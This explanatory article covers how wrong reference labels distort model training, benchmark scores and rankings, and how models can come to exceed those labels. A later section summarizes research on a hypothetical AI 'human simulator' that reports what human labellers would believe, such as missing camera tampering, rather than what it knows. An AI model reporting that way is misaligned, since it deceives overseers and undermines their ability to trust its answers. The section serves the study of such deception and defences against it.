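# Training models to exceed their reference labels without punishing them for it

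## Reference labels and the scores computed from them

A reference label is an answer that a person or program has attached to an example, such as a photograph, scan, sentence or mathematics problem. Developers train machine learning models largely by adjusting them until their outputs resemble these labels, and score the finished models by how often they match the labels on examples kept out of training. Some labels are wrong. When a model is right and the label is wrong, the score counts a correct answer as an error, and training on that label pushes the model towards the mistake. The problem grows as models improve, because such cases make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

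Object detection, the task of locating and naming things in pictures, offers a simple example. Since 2014 developers have relied on COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of about 123,000 photographs in which annotators outlined objects from 80 categories. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of these outlines and found photographs in which the annotators had outlined some of the apples but not others. If a detector correctly outlines one of the omitted apples, the scoring program counts it as a false detection because no label matches it. A weaker detector that missed the same apple would not be penalized. Singh and colleagues also checked about 2,500 outlines that detectors had predicted with high confidence, and accepted 1,056 as objects missing from the existing annotations.

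### The label and the true answer

The true answer is the correct one, whether or not anyone has recorded it. Researchers often use "ground truth" for both the true answer and the reference label. Kofler, Wahle and colleagues argue in *Approaching Peak Ground Truth* (2023) that the two should be kept apart, since even the trained experts who annotate medical images make errors. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021), Xu, Walder and Xu distinguish two corresponding scores. Label agreement is the probability that the model's output M equals the reference label L, and true accuracy is the probability that M equals the true answer T. Benchmarks usually report label agreement as "accuracy". A model exceeds its labels when M = T more often than L = T. Nobody can determine this from the labels alone, because the dataset does not include T.

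An output that differs from the reference label is a deviation. Whether a deviation deserves a penalty depends on which side is right.

| | Reference label right | Reference label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | The two match, and the model earns deserved credit. | The two differ. This is a correct deviation, and the model loses credit unjustly. |
| **Model wrong** | The two differ, and the model loses credit deservedly. | If the model repeats the label's mistake, it earns credit unjustly. If it makes another mistake, it loses credit deservedly. |

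The lower right cell splits only when a question has more than one wrong answer. A wrong model always matches a wrong label on a yes-or-no question, but two unrelated mistakes rarely match when the answer could be any number. How much the unjust penalties and unjust credit distort a comparison between models depends on how often each occurs.

### From label to loss, precision or reward

In supervised learning, where the model trains directly on labelled examples, a classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer. The loss is a number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the label, and training consists of many small changes to the model that lower it. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it:

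loss = −ln p(reference label)

An image region might contain an apple but be labeled "background". A model that gives "apple" a probability of 0.9 and "background" 0.1 then has a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, while a model with the two probabilities reversed has a loss of about 0.1. In a standard classifier, the training step lowers the internal score for "apple" in proportion to the probability the model gave it, so training pushes a confident correct model more strongly in the wrong direction than a hesitant one.

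This happens in object detection whenever annotators overlook an object. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) describes the usual rule, which treats a candidate region as a positive example if it overlaps a labelled box by more than a threshold such as 0.5, and as a negative example otherwise. Under that rule, an apple that annotators didn't box can become a training example of background.

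Scoring a detector takes more steps, because the program must first match predictions to labels. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. If a predicted box and a reference box are both 10 units square and are offset sideways by 2 units, they share 80 square units and cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. For outlines, also called masks, the program does the same with pixels. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rest of the procedure. A prediction is a true positive if it has the same class as a reference object and overlaps it enough, and each reference object can match only one prediction. All other predictions are false positives. The program sorts the predictions by confidence, then computes precision (the share of predictions so far that are true positives) and recall (the share of reference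 objects found so far) at each step down the list. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. COCO's headline figure averages it over all classes and over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

A missing label can lower a detector's average precision when it finds a real object. For example, a photograph contains three apples, and annotators boxed two. A detector finds all three and is most confident about the one without a box. After each detection, in order of confidence, precision is 0, 1/2, then 2/3, and recall is 0, 1/2, then 1. The standard calculation replaces each precision value with the highest value at that recall or beyond, which gives an average precision of 2/3. A detector that finds only the two boxed apples scores 1.

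Confident false positives lower a detector's score the most, and they are often disputable. Bolya and colleagues examined the 100 most confident cases in which Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector at the time, reported an object where COCO had only background. They attributed 50 to bad annotations, although that count includes ambiguous cases, such as whether a mannequin is a person.

Large language models bring in a third kind of comparison. Much of their later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. For tasks with a checkable result, the grader can simply give a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the stored one and 0 if it does not. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a plain-language account of such training, calls this a verifiable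 reward because a program decides it, rather than a person or a second neural network that could be fooled. The program checks only whether the answers match, so if the stored answer is wrong, correct rollouts earn 0 and training favours any rollouts for the same question that reproduce the mistake.

A correct rollout can also be marked wrong even when the key is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls comparing a final answer with a stored one "simple but brittle", because the model may write the right answer in another format. The key may also hold only one of several valid answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) separate errors in the stored answer from errors in the matching program. They regard matching errors as engineering faults that can often be fixed, and wrong stored answers on a large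 scale as the persistent difficulty.

In programming tasks, stored tests take the place of a stored answer, and they can be wrong in the same way. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but it still implies that at least 16% of all its problems have faulty tests.

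### Where reference labels come from

The cheapest human label is one person's answer. It depends on that person's attention, skill and reading of the instructions, and the question itself may be unclear. Text-to-SQL datasets, which pair questions in ordinary language with database queries, have serious problems with label errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 human-annotated examples from one such dataset and corrected 372. Expertise reduces the risk of error but doesn't remove it. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems written by specialists. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across the benchmark's tiers.

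Taking the majority answer from several people cancels mistakes they make independently, but not errors they share. As Xu and colleagues point out, two annotators can agree and both be wrong. COCO used eight annotators per image when naming and locating objects, but expert reviewers working with Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, estimated that the original labels miss 13.1% of visible objects. For the study's new labels, at least 11 people judged the class of each object, but all of them saw a suggested class first, and annotators tend to confirm suggestions. In a comparison sample of COCO kitchen objects, the suggestion raised the suggested class's share of the answers by 16.8 percentage points. More votes under the same conditions would not have removed that bias, so Penquitt and colleagues applied a statistical correction, which reduced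 it to 7.2 points.

Many labels come from records made for another purpose. For example, hospitals hold millions of scans with written reports, and a program can turn the reports into labels. But a radiologist may leave out a finding irrelevant to the doctor's question, and the program may misread a negation or a hedge. Labels derived from an older dataset also have that dataset's gaps. POPE, which tests whether image-reading models describe objects that are not there, draws on COCO for its yes-or-no questions. *DASH* (2025) shows four pictures in which the object is plainly present but the stored answer is "no". A model that correctly answers "yes" to these questions is scored as inventing the object.

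A weaker model can supply labels very cheaply, and developers may have no other choice when people cannot label enough data. The model's mistakes tend to depend on the question, so similar questions get similar wrong answers.

A later outcome, such as a biopsy result or a loan default, is often the closest thing to the true answer. But it arrives late and for only some cases. It can also depend on what people did in the meantime. If a counsellor rightly judges a caller to be at risk of suicide, and the caller survives because the counsellor helped, the recorded outcome makes the judgment look wrong.

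### Random and systematic label errors

A random label error can't be predicted from the input, as when an annotator who knows the difference between a cup and a bowl clicks the wrong button. A model can reproduce such an error only by memorising the example. A systematic label error follows a pattern in the input. For example, COCO's drawing tool let annotators trace an object's outer edge but not cut holes inside it, so the outline of a pair of scissors includes the finger holes as part of the object. Singh and colleagues found that nearly 2,000 outlines in their corrected validation set needed at least one hole. They warn that a detector trained on the original outlines may learn never to predict holes, and scoring it against the original labels would reward it for that.

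Random errors in the labels limit how much a high score can mean. Kofler and colleagues use the term "peak ground truth" for the point beyond which matching the labels more closely no longer improves real-world performance, since a model that matched them perfectly would have to reproduce every error. The idea is theoretical, and they do not measure the point directly, but they suggest that it probably lies between how well different experts agree with each other and how well one expert agrees with their own earlier labels. Systematic errors make this estimate too high, because experts who make the same mistake still agree with each other.

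The usual way of finding label errors has a similar weakness. *KisMATH* (2025) describes a check of 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, that examined only those where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the answer key. It found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions. The check would have missed any problem on which o3 and the key were wrong in the same way, so the true number may be higher. The filter in *Aryabhata 2* (2026), an account of training a model on advanced science and mathematics problems, has the same weakness. After noticing wrong answer keys in their data, the developers kept a question only if at least one of several solutions from another model matched the key. This removes many wrong keys, but it can also discard hard questions with correct keys, and it keeps a wrong key if even one sampled solution matches it.

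### Meehl, Goldberg and the models of clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed studies comparing human judgment with simple statistical models. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), summarised the studies as indicating that a linear model, which is a weighted sum of numerical facts such as test scores and grades, predicted outcomes better than the intuition of supposedly skilled people. Those models were trained on actual outcomes. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg asked whether a model could outperform a clinician if its only training labels were that clinician's judgments.

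Goldberg used data that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, working from each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model that predicted the ratings from the scores. He then compared both the ratings and the model's predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses, which were themselves reference labels made by people. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions correlated 0.31. For 86% of the psychologists, the model fitted to their ratings did better than they did. When Goldberg fitted the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the figure was still 72%.

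The improvement was small, and it came from consistency. A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same profile differently on two days, whereas a formula always gives the same result. A rough estimate from Goldberg's equations is that, for the typical psychologist, removing the inconsistency raised the correlation by about 0.07, while discarding valid judgments that a weighted sum cannot express lowered it by a little under 0.05. The method gained nothing when Goldberg applied it to the average rating of all 29 psychologists, because averaging had already removed most of the random error. That average reached a correlation of 0.35 and its model 0.33. Goldberg also quoted an earlier warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about the evidence, a model fitted to their judgments will reproduce it.

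## When label errors only lower the score and when they reverse the ranking

Random label errors lower the scores of all good models, but the better model normally stays ahead. If the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn, a model gains points by repeating them, and a less accurate model can finish first. Goldberg's formulas showed a similar difference between the effects of inconsistency and shared misconceptions.

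### Random errors lower the scores

Suppose that a question has K possible answers, that a model gives the true answer with probability a, and that the reference label is right with probability q. Suppose also that label errors are independent of the input and the model's errors, and spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong answers. The model and the label are both right with probability aq. They are both wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − q), and then the label lands on the model's particular wrong answer one time in K − 1. Adding the two cases gives:

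label agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)/(K − 1)

Each point of true accuracy a model gains raises its label agreement by (Kq − 1)/(K − 1) points. This is positive when q exceeds 1/K, that is, when the labels are better than random guesses.

For a yes-or-no question with labels that are 90% accurate, the formula reduces to 0.1 + 0.8a. A perfect model scores 90%, a model with 97% true accuracy scores 87.6%, and one with 80% scores 74%. The label errors preserve the order but shrink each gap by a fifth. A tester comparing two models on the same questions therefore needs about 1.6 times as many questions (1/0.8²) to tell them apart with the same confidence. With ten possible answers, even very poor labels preserve the order. If only 20% of the labels are right, a perfect model scores 20% and a model that is right half the time scores about 14%.

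Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derive the same straight-line relation in terms of error rates. They checked it by training a neural network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after changing 36% of the labels at random. After each pass through the training data, they measured the network's accuracy against both the altered and the correct labels, and the results fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

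A ranking can still become useless if the gaps between systems' scores shrink below the chance variation between test sets. *SALUS* (2026) describes an automated audit of text-to-SQL benchmarks and estimates that 37% of the labels in the BIRD benchmark's development set are wrong. At that rate, the ranking cannot reliably separate the top system from the next 20.

### Copied errors can put the wrong model first

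Now suppose the labels are still 90% accurate, but the wrong 10% follow a pattern. One model ignores the pattern, another has learned half of it, and a third has learned all of it. None of them makes any other mistake.

| Model | True accuracy | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 90% |
| Repeats half of the label errors | 95% | 95% |
| Repeats every label error | 90% | 100% |

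Label agreement ranks the three in exactly the wrong order. A developer who used it to choose between them would pick the least accurate.

A short formula covers the cases in between. On correctly labelled examples, label agreement and true accuracy are the same thing, so any difference between them comes from the wrongly labelled ones. Let s be the share of wrong labels that the model repeats, and t the share of wrongly labelled examples for which it gives the true answer. Then:

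label agreement − true accuracy = (1 − q)(s − t)

The score understates a model's accuracy if the model corrects more wrong labels than it repeats, and overstates it if the model repeats more than it corrects. Xu and colleagues prove that agreement with pooled human labels can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy. Such a bound needs some assurance that the model repeats no more wrong labels than it corrects, and we cannot get that from the labels alone.

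Patterned errors are common in current language-model benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes several kinds, found by inspecting suspicious items by hand. RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, contains many pairs in which the response labeled better is very short and the other is detailed but has a deliberately inserted flaw. The short response can be worse, because its brevity may matter more than the flaw. A model that preferred short responses would still get credit for these pairs. Wrong answers from older datasets such as GSM8K also reappear in newer benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants, so a single mistake can count many times.

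### Training on the two kinds of error

Cross-entropy loss behaves in a similar way. Suppose that a fraction e of the labels on a yes-or-no task are wrong at random, and that a model gives probability p to the true answer. Its expected loss is:

expected loss = −(1 − e) ln p − e ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is zero where (1 − e)/p = e/(1 − p), so the loss is lowest at p = 1 − e. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that is 90% confident in the true answer has an expected loss of about 0.33, and one that is 99% confident has 0.47. Random errors therefore make the model less confident, but it still chooses the true answer. With K possible answers, the best model assigns probability 1 − e to the true answer and e/(K − 1) to each of the others. The true answer remains the most probable as long as e is below (K − 1)/K, or equivalently, q is above 1/K.

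Sometimes the input leaves the answer uncertain. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) shows that on a two-class task, flipping each label with probability ρ multiplies the distance between each class probability and one half by 1 − 2ρ. For example, if 80% of patients with a certain test result have a disease and 10% of the labels are flipped at random, 74% of those patients will be labeled as having it. As long as ρ is below one half, each probability stays on the same side of one half.

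Systematic errors are more common for some kinds of input than for others. Suppose annotators label 60% of photographs of wolves in snow as dogs. The lowest loss on those photographs then comes from giving "dog" a probability of 0.6, so a well-trained model will call the wolves dogs. This happens even if such photographs make up a tiny part of the dataset and only 1% of all the labels are wrong. The model's choice depends on whether the right label is the most common one for each kind of input it can recognize. Toner and Storkey call label errors "class-preserving" when they meet this condition.

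Two sets of labels with the same error rate can also have different effects in training, because errors concentrated on questions the model already gets wrong reinforce those mistakes. *SIMIT* (2026), which presents a method for image-and-language models to improve themselves at test time, measures the overlap between label errors and the model's existing mistakes as well as the overall error rate.

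### What the theorems guarantee

Much of the theory assumes class-conditional noise, in which the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class. Annotators may then confuse cups with bowls more often than with cars, but they mislabel an obvious cup as often as a hard-to-recognize one. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) also assumes that the right label for each class is more common than any single wrong one, and that the models under consideration include a perfect one. It proves that the perfect model then has the highest possible agreement with the labels, equal to the labels' own accuracy, and that any model whose agreement approaches this maximum also approaches perfect accuracy.

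The theorem doesn't guarantee that label agreement ranks imperfect models correctly. Suppose that cups and bowls are equally common, and that annotators label every bowl correctly but call 40% of cups bowls. A perfect model has a label agreement of 80%. A model that recognizes every cup but mistakes 10% of bowls for cups has a true accuracy of 95% and an agreement of 75%. A model that recognizes every bowl but mistakes a random 25% of cups for bowls has a true accuracy of 87.5% and an agreement of 77.5%. This less accurate model has the higher agreement because, like the annotators, it mistakes cups for bowls.

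On two-class tasks, this bias is fairly easy to correct. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) points out that the best classifier for the faulty labels differs from the best one for the true answers only in its threshold. In the example, only 60% of cups carry the right label, so a model trained on the labels should answer "cup" when the true probability of a cup is above 5/6 rather than 1/2. Clear pictures are unaffected, and a developer who knows the error rates can move the threshold back.

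Real annotators make more mistakes on some inputs than on others of the same class. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Label Noise* (2024), analyse this more general case. They call a task "immune" to label errors if, for every input, the most probable label is also the most probable true answer. They prove two theorems about when this holds:

- If the input always determines the true answer, a task is immune exactly when the right label is more probable than each wrong label for every input. Error rates may vary between inputs, and on a ten-class task almost 90% of the labels can be wrong.
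- If the input may leave the true answer uncertain, only evenly spread errors guarantee immunity for every possible task. The error rate can still vary between inputs, but for any given input all the wrong labels must be equally probable.

Zhu and colleagues changed MNIST labels at random and found that a small network stayed close to its best accuracy until about 90% of the labels were wrong, then failed abruptly. More data of the same kind doesn't help when the most probable label is wrong for some inputs. If those inputs make up a share ε of the total and there are K classes, then in the worst case any method that learns only from those labels loses at least ε(K − 1)/K in accuracy.

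The share of examples whose most probable label is wrong can be much smaller than the overall error rate. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a set of small pictures labeled by ordinary annotators, about 40% of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained one classifier on these labels and another on the correct ones, compared the probabilities the two assigned, and conjectured that the most probable label is wrong for at most 4% of pictures. The estimate depends on how well the two classifiers capture the real probabilities.

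Choosing among a given set of imperfect models is harder. Toner and Storkey prove that only one kind of label error keeps the most accurate model ranked first for all models and data. The errors must be spread evenly across the wrong classes, equally frequent for all inputs, and rare enough that the right label is still the most common. To show what can go wrong otherwise, they trained decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple tests, on data in which 42% of labels had been switched to one particular other class. The tree depth with the highest label agreement had a true accuracy 18% below that of the best depth.

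In Toner and Storkey's experiments, neural networks did much better than the worst case the theorems describe. Developers often stop training when accuracy on a separate validation set begins to fall, and Toner and Storkey tried this with both faulty and correct validation labels. Over ten datasets and six loss functions, the faulty labels gave results as good as the correct ones, within the margin of error, in 93% of cases. Choosing a model by faulty labels therefore often works. But Toner and Storkey had added all the label errors artificially, and correct labels gave better results as soon as the errors stopped being class-preserving.

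Most of these guarantees also assume plentiful data. A large network can match every label in a small training set, including the random errors. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with eight possible inputs, two classes and a 25% error rate. A classifier fitted to one label per input reproduces the errors and is right on 75% of inputs. With 32 labels, the best possible classifier can match only 75% of them but is right on all eight inputs.

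### Locating peak ground truth

Kofler and colleagues define peak ground truth as the point beyond which matching the labels more closely stops improving real-world performance. In these simple cases, that point can be calculated exactly. If the labels on a yes-or-no task are 90% accurate, a perfect model scores 90%, and over many examples a model can only score higher by repeating label errors. Unlike ordinary overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely, this can happen on test examples the model has never seen. Kofler and colleagues add that a badly chosen metric can also cause a peak.

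They estimate the peak using the agreement between raters as a lower bound and one rater's agreement with their own earlier labels as an upper bound. They consider a model that scores above the upper bound to have started fitting the raters' mistakes.

The 90% example shows how this estimate can fail. If raters make new random mistakes on 10% of cases each time they label, two raters agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of cases, and so do two attempts by the same rater. Both bounds are then 82%, so a perfect model, which scores 90%, would wrongly appear to be fitting mistakes. If all raters instead make the same mistakes on 10% of cases, both bounds rise to 100%, although the peak is still at 90%.

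Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found in simulations that a model can agree with an annotator more closely than two annotators agree with each other, especially when the annotators are inconsistent and apply different criteria. If the errors are random and the raters equally good, 82% agreement implies that the labels are 90% accurate, but a tester cannot confirm those conditions from agreement figures alone.

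### Rankings before and after correction

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) was an early large study of real label errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used trained models to flag labels that looked wrong in ten widely used test sets, then showed each flagged example to five crowd workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this measure, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Experts then checked a sample that included photographs the models had not flagged, which raised the ImageNet estimate to nearly 20%. Many of the additional cases were photographs showing objects from more than one category.

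When Northcutt and colleagues corrected ImageNet's labels, the overall ranking of 34 models barely changed. But the ranking nearly reversed on the 1,428 photographs for which workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large model, fell from 1st on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers then simulated a noisier dataset by randomly removing correctly labelled photographs until mislabelled ones made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. At that point, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

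Part of the reversal is arithmetic, because no single answer can match both the original and the corrected label. The selection of photographs may also have contributed. Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to flag the ImageNet errors and kept the photographs for which workers preferred its predicted label, which favours models that resemble it. That doesn't easily explain why ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50. The researchers suggested that larger models fit systematic errors more closely, but left open whether this came from errors in the training data, from tuning models on faulty test labels, or from the change in the data caused by correcting the labels. All of these models are now obsolete, so the study is weak evidence about whether small models have an advantage today.

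More recent corrections have had mixed effects. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines image benchmarks made up of photographs that earlier models got wrong, and reports that correcting the labels changed accuracy more than rankings. A model's accuracy can also stay almost the same even when many of its answers are regraded. On one group of photographs, 26% of a model's supposed errors became correct answers after correction, while 13% of its supposed successes became errors because it had named objects that were not in the picture. These changes almost cancelled out, so the model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

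Text-to-SQL rankings changed much more. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes correcting a random sample of BIRD's development set. Systems ranked much the same on the uncorrected sample as on the full set, but their ranking after correction correlated only weakly with the old one. On three of the questions, correction turned a failure by one system, CHESS, into a success and a success by another, SFT CodeS-15B, into a failure.

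A second test set may not settle which ranking to trust. *SALUS* compares the ranking on BIRD's development labels with the official one, which uses hidden test labels, and finds that they agree on the order of about 83% of pairs among the top 30 systems. This could mean both rankings reflect real skill, or that both sets of labels contain the same kinds of error.

### Models that predict the labeller

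A model that learns to predict what the labeller will say could repeat every systematic label error. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, argues that faulty labels favour such a model over one that reports what it knows.

Their main example is an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the security cameras will show. To do this well, it must keep track of what is really happening, including whether a thief has tampered with a camera. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on answers they worked out from the video.

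Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into words, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. If the labellers are always right, both reporters match every label. If a trick with the camera fools the labellers, the simulator matches the wrong label and the translator doesn't, so the simulator has the lower loss. Christiano and colleagues credit an earlier version of this argument to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

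The main text says that any human mistake would favour the simulator, but an appendix states the condition more narrowly, as systematic error. A random slip gives the simulator no advantage, because understanding the labeller doesn't help to predict it. The same appendix offers several ways to deal with the errors that remain:

- **Penalize only clear mistakes.** The trainers generate an alternative to the reporter's answer and penalize the answer only if people judge it unambiguously worse than the alternative. An honest answer then loses nothing in cases where people are merely unsure.
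- **Train an AI critic.** The critic points out how a labeller might be mistaken, and the labeller can decline to judge. This discards some examples but removes confident mistakes.
- **Learn from fewer examples.** If 10,000 labels are enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do little harm. But the method used to reduce the number of labels must not itself favour the simulator.
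- **Recheck influential labels.** If a handful of examples would tip training towards the simulator, developers may be able to find them by their unusually large effect on the model, then relabel or discard them.

Christiano and colleagues consider label errors less of an obstacle than the tie between the translator and the simulator when the labels are perfect. Training would then settle on one or the other according to its inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions over others that fit equally well. A bias towards the translator would also outweigh a few label errors, but with a bias towards the simulator, even perfect labels would not be enough.

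Giving training the right bias is difficult. Some proposals would penalize a reporter that developers could easily adapt to predict people's answers on other tasks, since this would suggest that the reporter is a simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the simulator's workings are so scrambled that nobody can adapt it. This simulator would avoid the penalty and might still be simpler and faster than the translator.

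The argument also has a gap, because training does not always find the model with the lowest loss. It changes an existing model in small steps, which may reinforce honest reporting before they produce a detailed model of the labeller. Christiano and colleagues themselves say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Toner and Storkey's results are mildly encouraging, since their networks' true accuracy usually peaked at about the same time as their agreement with the labels. But those networks were image classifiers with artificial label errors, and had nothing like a model of the person who wrote the labels.

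*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using a model's ability to predict its evaluators. During training, developers tell the model how good the oversight is in each case, from poor to good. When the model is in use, they ask it for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The proposal relies on earlier evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that their internal states contain information about what is true. Its weak point is that the model must generalize from the evaluators in training to an ideal one. If even the best evaluators in training share a misconception, nothing in their labels would indicate that an ideal evaluator would disagree.

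## How a model trained on faulty labels becomes more accurate than they are

A model can become more accurate than its labels because it averages out the mistakes of many labellers, because it lacks the capacity to store individual mistakes, because it learns the common pattern before the exceptions, or because earlier training had already given it the ability to do better. All four mechanisms work against random label errors, but some handle systematic errors better than others.

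### Averaging many labellers

Suppose each labeller answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, because all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). A majority vote of five is right 94.2% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is right 98.8% of the time.

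A model can gain the same benefit when each example has only one label. If different people label a thousand similar photographs of cups, a network fitted to those labels learns roughly how often people call such a picture a cup. Choosing the most probable label then amounts to taking a majority vote.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained networks to predict the next move in written records of online games, leaving out all players above a chosen rating. The training data included moves and results, but no rules and no judgments of how good a move was. They then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

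These results depend on temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks among possible answers. At temperature 1, a network that gives a blunder a probability of 0.3 plays it three times in ten, while near temperature 0 it always plays the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every player is equally likely to have supplied a given move, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot outperform the best player, because its expected result is the average of the players' expected results. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, so much of the gain seems to come from avoiding blunders at critical moments.

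Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, whereas 1500-rated players share more of their weaknesses. The stronger players' moves did vary less in positions that occurred often. But both successful networks stopped near 1500, which could also reflect a limit on what networks of this size learned from game records.

Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on invented facts written by simulated experts. When each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. The experts' mistakes were scattered, so the right answer was usually the most common one. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single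 expert.

The benefit shrinks when labellers make the same mistakes. If each rater's error has variance σ² and any two raters' errors have correlation r, the average of k raters has an error variance of:

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

With r = 0.2, averaging five raters reduces the variance to 36% of a single rater's, but averaging even a thousand cannot bring it below 20%. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports this kind of plateau when people estimate how a particular group would judge something.

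People labeling ordinary images also make some of the same mistakes. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected the CIFAR-10N labels, three for each of 50,000 small pictures. About 18% of single labels were wrong, compared with 9% of majority labels. If the errors had been independent and evenly spread over the nine wrong classes, the majority would have been wrong only about 6% of the time. In CIFAR-100N, a companion set with 100 classes, the most common label for pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was a wrong one, so more votes would not correct the error.

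Averaging can still work if the people who know better supply more of the data. Abreu and colleagues simulated experts who had misconceptions about most subjects but wrote mainly about what they knew. With enough such experts, the model became highly accurate even when each of them knew 10% of the facts or less. A labelling project that assigns examples at random loses this advantage. *REALM* (2026) partly makes up for this with a training method that estimates each annotator's expertise using only the record of who gave which label. But it treats every label as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess, so if most annotators share a misconception, they will appear to be the reliable ones.

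### Too little room for exceptions

Goldberg's formulas were too simple to store a psychologist's occasional odd ratings, but modern networks usually can. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes a 2016 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that networks easily fit completely random labels. Standard regularization, which changes training to discourage complicated solutions, did not prevent this.

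In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a network with about 670,000 weights on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, after replacing between 20% and 80% of the labels with wrong ones. By the end of training, its accuracy on new digits had fallen an average of 40.3 percentage points below its best. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the fall only to 39.5 points.

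Restricting a model's capacity to memorize wrong labels can help. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, leaves a pretrained model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, a correction of rank 8 has only about 65,500. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues (2024) found LoRA and similar methods generally worked better than full fine-tuning when 20–60% of labels were wrong. They attributed this to the correction's limited capacity to memorize.

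Limiting a model's capacity does not stop it from learning a simple systematic error. Learning "wolves in snow are dogs" takes far less capacity than memorizing a list of unrelated mistakes. A small model will fail to learn a systematic error only if the pattern is too complicated for it, and it may then fail to learn valid distinctions as well.

### The common pattern comes first

Large networks can become more accurate than their labels for a time during training, even when they have the capacity to memorize every wrong label. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones.

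Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, after changing 40% of the training labels at random. During training, they tracked the share of mislabelled pictures for which the network gave the true class, the wrong label, or neither. The share with the true class rose at first, although training pushed the network towards the wrong label on every one. It then fell as the network memorized the wrong labels.

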